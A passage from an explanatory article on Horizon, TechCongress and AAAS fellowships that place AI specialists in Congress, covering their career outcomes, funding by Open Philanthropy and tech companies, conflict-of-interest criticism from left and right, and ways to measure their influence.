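| Binghamton University, July 2026 | Over 90% took full-time policy or government jobs |

*2026 Horizon Fellowship* gave both figures, 100% and over 90%, and the difference between them was graduate school, so the drop does not show that people began leaving. The notice that Binghamton University published a year later gives only the lower figure. Perhaps someone has since left for other work, which was always likely as the programme grew, or perhaps Horizon preferred the simpler claim.

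TechCongress's 27% and Horizon's 90% are not comparable because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress, while Horizon counts all policy jobs, which would include a permanent post at a think tank. Horizon does not say how many of its alumni work for the government, or how many work for each party in Congress. The Examiner describes two fellows, one at House Foreign Affairs and one at the agency that enforces export controls, who both received offers to stay in government.

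Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reviewed Horizon when Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. The charity interviewed several current and former fellows and several other people in Washington policy. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence, but still recommended Horizon to donors as one of the best options in its field.

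That review is better than nothing, because someone other than Horizon asked the questions. But the fellows had reason to be grateful to the programme, and the review reports no interviews with anyone Horizon had turned down.

### Careers, access and votes

Some of these people would have gone into government anyway. Moore told the House committee that 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress over the previous year, some of them willing to take six-figure pay cuts. Someone who would give up that much to work in Congress was unusually committed to public service before the fellowship. If 90% of Horizon's alumni stay in policy, the programme's effect is the difference between that figure and the share who would have worked in policy without it, and nobody has measured that share.

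The programmes could fairly easily estimate how much the fellowships affect careers by comparing fellows with rejected candidates. The people TechCongress turns down after its longer interview are probably much like the fellows it accepts. If half of them were working in policy two years later, the fellowship would deserve much less credit for its fellows' careers than if almost none were. Neither programme appears to have published such a comparison.

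The effect on members is harder to isolate, because offices also choose whether to take fellows. The 2018 evaluation traced seven of ten decisions to host a fellow to the member's committee assignments. A Republican senator who takes an AI fellow and later sponsors an AI bill may have wanted the fellow because he was already planning the bill.

Fellows and hosts also choose each other partly for fit. The fellow who went to Rounds in 2025 had been a data scientist at WPA Intelligence, a Republican polling firm. Ocasio-Cortez's fellow had served on the transition committee of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who is a democratic socialist like her. A shared outlook may help a fellow win trust quickly, but it also makes the fellow less likely to bring in an unfamiliar view.

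No published study appears to have tested whether hosting a fellow makes a member's views or votes on AI less partisan. Moore came closest to claiming this when he testified that fellows come from across the political spectrum, train together and often go on to collaborate, at a time when such relationships are becoming rarer in Congress. This is plausible, and staffers who know each other can make it easier for their bosses to sponsor a bill together. But he gave no figures, and staff who get along can still work for members who vote along party lines. In the 2018 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, one fellow described partisan pressure on staff, who were careful not to press companies or agencies harder than their party usually did.

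A reasonable test would compare offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but went without because the fellows chose other offers. A researcher could look at which AI bills the members sponsored, whether they found partners in the other party, and how they talked about the risks. Floor votes would be less useful, because few AI bills get that far. TechCongress has reached only 20 Republican members in 11 years, so the sample would be small, and even a careful study could miss a modest effect. It might still detect a large one, such as former hosts joining bipartisan AI bills at twice the rate of the offices that missed out.

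## Criticism over funders, conflicts of interest and agenda, and the replies

Nobody has measured how much fellows change what members of Congress do, so critics have concentrated on who pays the fellows. The argument became prominent on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused mainly on Horizon, whose first fellows had just finished their year.

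### What Politico documented

Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. Three worked for the senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Other current and former fellows were at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, three federal departments and several think tanks. The four senators were two Democrats and two Republicans, roughly the spread that supporters of party balance hope for.

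Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. In a document last updated in August 2022, it said it was open to applicants who shared its concern about global catastrophes, but that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By the time Bordelon wrote, the wording about catastrophic risks no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page. Both organisations told him they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even if that is true, the first class may have leaned towards people worried about catastrophic risk, because the invitation gave them more reason to apply.

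Bordelon reported less about the fellows' work. Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would draft legislation and educate members, and photographs showed two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices, inside a closed Senate forum on AI. He did not identify any clause that a fellow had written to suit the funder, or any instruction from the funder to a fellow.

Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI policy and was mostly helping with a commission on biotechnology. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. The claim that fellows were steering Congress towards their funder's concerns is an inference from the established facts of their placements and funding.

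### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit that funder. In his view, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Open Philanthropy had close ties to two AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and that the board member had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the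 stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Some effective altruists who thought Politico was unfair about AI risk still considered these ties reasonable to raise.

The replies address the suspicion that somebody is profiting. They do not meet Stretton's broader standard, because Open Philanthropy plainly had a policy interest in getting Washington to take catastrophic AI risk seriously. But that standard would also stop a health foundation from paying for a doctor to work on health policy, an arrangement Congress has accepted for decades. The House's narrower rule, which bars work that benefits a fellow's sponsor, does not make clear whether a law that advances the sponsor's cause without earning it money counts as a benefit.

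Bordelon (2023) soon reported a more direct case in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, had sent six AI fellows to the Senate, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had paid about 35% of the cost. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to the head of AAAS over dinner and helped to raise the money. AAAS said the companies had no say in whom it chose or where they went. Stretton compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His comparison fits these fellows better than Horizon's, since the companies themselves were helping to pay for people who worked on rules for those companies.

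Defenders of outside fellows answer that relying on companies for advice is worse. Moore told Bordelon that when he had to advise Waxman on a cybersecurity bill, nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Companies have plenty of people ready to help. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts 2025 lobbying spending at $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together and $26 million for Meta.

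Some of Horizon's fellows have come from large AI companies. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees are sometimes quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. Some are, but an office cannot easily tell in advance whether a particular fellow will be.

### Disclosure and donor rules

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. For comparison, he imagined the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using an arm's-length foundation to supply foreign policy experts to congressional offices.

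Levine said Horizon's founders started as consultants to Open Philanthropy because they did not yet have a legal entity that could pay fellows, and that even then Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing them. The link was also public, since Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its website and Horizon published its fellows' biographies. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro's Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence, a word Bordelon's evidence does not support.

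Skaggs had a better case on the amounts. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent since the first grant. Tax filings have since disclosed some of the amounts. Grantable, a grants database, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%, in 2023.

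Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for individual donors and pass it on. The filings do not name those donors, so the original source of almost half the recorded money is unknown. The public register that Moore proposed to the House in 2021 was meant to close this kind of gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that federal agencies have a similar problem. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the personnel office lacked complete data on outside staff in agencies.

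| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company money | None | None | About 35% |
| Largest funder | Good Ventures, 39% of recorded grants, 2022–2024 | No funder above 25% of the budget | Not given |
| Donors' say over fellows | None, under its fundraising policy | None over selection, training or offices | None over selection or offices for the companies |

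The entry on company money for Horizon comes from fundsforNGOs, a site for grant seekers. TechCongress says its rules go well beyond congressional ethics requirements. Its cap on any one funder's share is the strongest safeguard in the table, because a programme can more easily risk offending a donor who supplies a quarter of its budget than one who supplies most of it. But Impala, another grants database, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress, and a cap on each direct funder does not show whose money Horizon was passing on. TechCongress also began with tech money, from Hoffman, before it stopped taking company funds.

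Horizon has a distinctive rule about donors' motives. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it refuses money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". The rule would exclude a donor who wanted fellows to promote a licensing bill, but not one who expected better-informed offices to come to share the donor's worries about AI, because that donor would not need to ask for anything specific. In a note to the interview, the Chronicle's editors listed other supporters of Horizon, including the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The latter is presumably the fund of Joe Lonsdale, a Republican donor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir.

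### Present harms and licensing

Two computer scientists told Bordelon that the network was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a co-author of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He argued that Congress has little time for technology and may get only one chance to act.

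Zwetsloot replied that fellows and hosts choose the work. He told the Chronicle that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. Horizon chose those examples, so they show that some fellows worked on present problems but not how many did.

Venkatasubramanian's fear that there would be only one chance looks less justified three years later. In 2026, members of Congress have been considering both the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for chatbot users, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on catastrophic risk. Interest in catastrophic risk has evidently not shut out present harms, although those harms might have had more attention without Open Philanthropy's spending.

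Most of that spending went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 and had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019. The clearest case Bordelon found of someone promoting a particular policy to both parties also came from a think tank. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who was not a Horizon fellow, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people at a group of philanthropies. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan was not final.

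Raji thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, since few other companies could afford to comply. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden rich companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. They may both be right, because the rules would give an advantage to start-ups that stay below the threshold, but a start-up trying to grow past it would find compliance harder to afford than the leaders would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have since chosen audits and reporting instead of licensing.

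### Criticism from the right

Conservatives took up many of the same facts. In July 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies about AI staff whose salaries came from outside government. In *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (Senate Commerce Committee), he named Moskovitz as the person paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy from the inside, but grants from a foundation do not show that. Cruz's letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Bordelon's article for critics' concerns, and the Washington Examiner later quoted the same words from Stretton. Several accounts of the problem therefore rest on one piece of reporting. Cruz has benefited from a fellowship himself, since TechCongress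 lists him among the members its fellows have served.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner wrote about another case, a Horizon fellow in the Senate office of Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While the fellow was there, Banks's staff and those of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, but received no response.

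Banks was suspicious of China before Horizon existed, though the timing is suggestive. In 2021 he sponsored the Countering Communist China Act in the House. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reports that he defended the chip measure as an "America First amendment" and that Nvidia's side used the label "doomer" against its opponents. Like other hosts, he may have taken a fellow because he already planned to act. Drafts or emails from his office could show who proposed what, but nobody has published any.

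Even if the fellow did help, people would disagree about what that meant. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) describes a Republican and a Democrat working together on AI chips, and the Republican pressing on although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was urging senators to drop the measure. Supporters of party balance would count this as a success, while a critic of Open Philanthropy would see it as a donor's priorities turning up in both parties.

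TechCongress has drawn milder criticism. InfluenceWatch points to early support from the Ford Foundation, Moore's work training Democratic staffers, and a statement on TechCongress's website that diversity, equity and inclusion "should be central to all of our work". The current page refers to "ideological diversity" instead. The new wording may help with Republican offices, but it is weak evidence of whom TechCongress picks.

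The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 with documents about Ben Buchanan, who worked in the Biden White House on loan from the Georgetown centre and helped design the limits on chip exports. He was not a Horizon fellow, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so his case is weak evidence about the fellowships. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Many Horizon fellows probably agreed with their funder beforehand too, which makes the funder's influence harder to see, because a donor can affect policy by paying for some people's careers without changing anybody's mind.

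By September 2026 the link to effective altruism had become a political problem of its own. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". A Republican member who takes a Horizon fellow now risks being labelled an effective altruist. If enough Republican offices decide the risk is too high, Horizon's funding will help produce the partisan divide that supporters hoped the placements would prevent.

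### One outlook in both parties

Splitting the fellows evenly between the parties does not answer the worry that they think alike. If most of them share one view of AI, they bring that view to both parties. Members of Congress might then take bipartisan agreement as a sign that an idea has survived scrutiny from both parties, when both had heard it from people with the same background. Raji told Bordelon that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology". Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* went further, claiming that effective altruists were dominating how Congress, the White House and think tanks approached AI.

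Horizon says it has no policy agenda, but some of its supporters in the AI safety community hope that fellows will keep AI safety from becoming one party's issue. That requires at least some fellows to care about AI safety and pass that concern on. If they do, it is fair to call the programme a form of influence, even when nobody gives them instructions. If they do not, the programme may still improve Congress's technical advice, but it will do little for AI safety in particular. A fellow could take a middle course by teaching an office to judge claims about catastrophic risk and letting it reach its own conclusions, which should satisfy supporters who are confident in their evidence.

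Little is known about fellows' opinions. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. The Examiner also found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The essays are better evidence because anyone can read them, but a large majority of fellows could still disagree with them. TechCongress's recent fellows have worked on quite different subjects for Republicans and Democrats, though they could still share an outlook.

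Groups with a common origin can also have different messages. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a conservative campaign on the dangers of AI, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early money from Open Philanthropy. The campaign's press release attacked "Big Tech billionaires" for removing Trump from their platforms. Conservatives had evidently adapted the argument to their own concerns, but critics could answer that the underlying worry still came from the same funder.

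An anonymous survey of fellows before training and again after a year in their host offices would help to settle the matter. It could ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and whether they favour export controls, licensing or no new rules. If Horizon's fellows already shared views before training that were far from those of other AI specialists, the likely cause would be selection. If their views converged during the ten weeks of group training, the likely cause would be the training. If their views diverged again once they reached Republican and Democratic offices, that would count against the objection, because it would mean that hosts influence fellows at least as much as fellows influence hosts.

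Researchers could also compare the memos that fellows write. If Horizon fellows recommended the same measures to both parties, in offices that had shown no earlier interest in them, that would be strong evidence of a shared agenda. If fellows on opposite sides of the same AI bill each helped their host office make its best case, that would be good evidence against one. TechCongress is a useful comparison because it recruits separately and limits the share of its funding that comes from any one funder. If its fellows in similar offices recommended the same measures about as often as Horizon's, the more likely cause would be what technical people tend to believe about AI, rather than Open Philanthropy's money.
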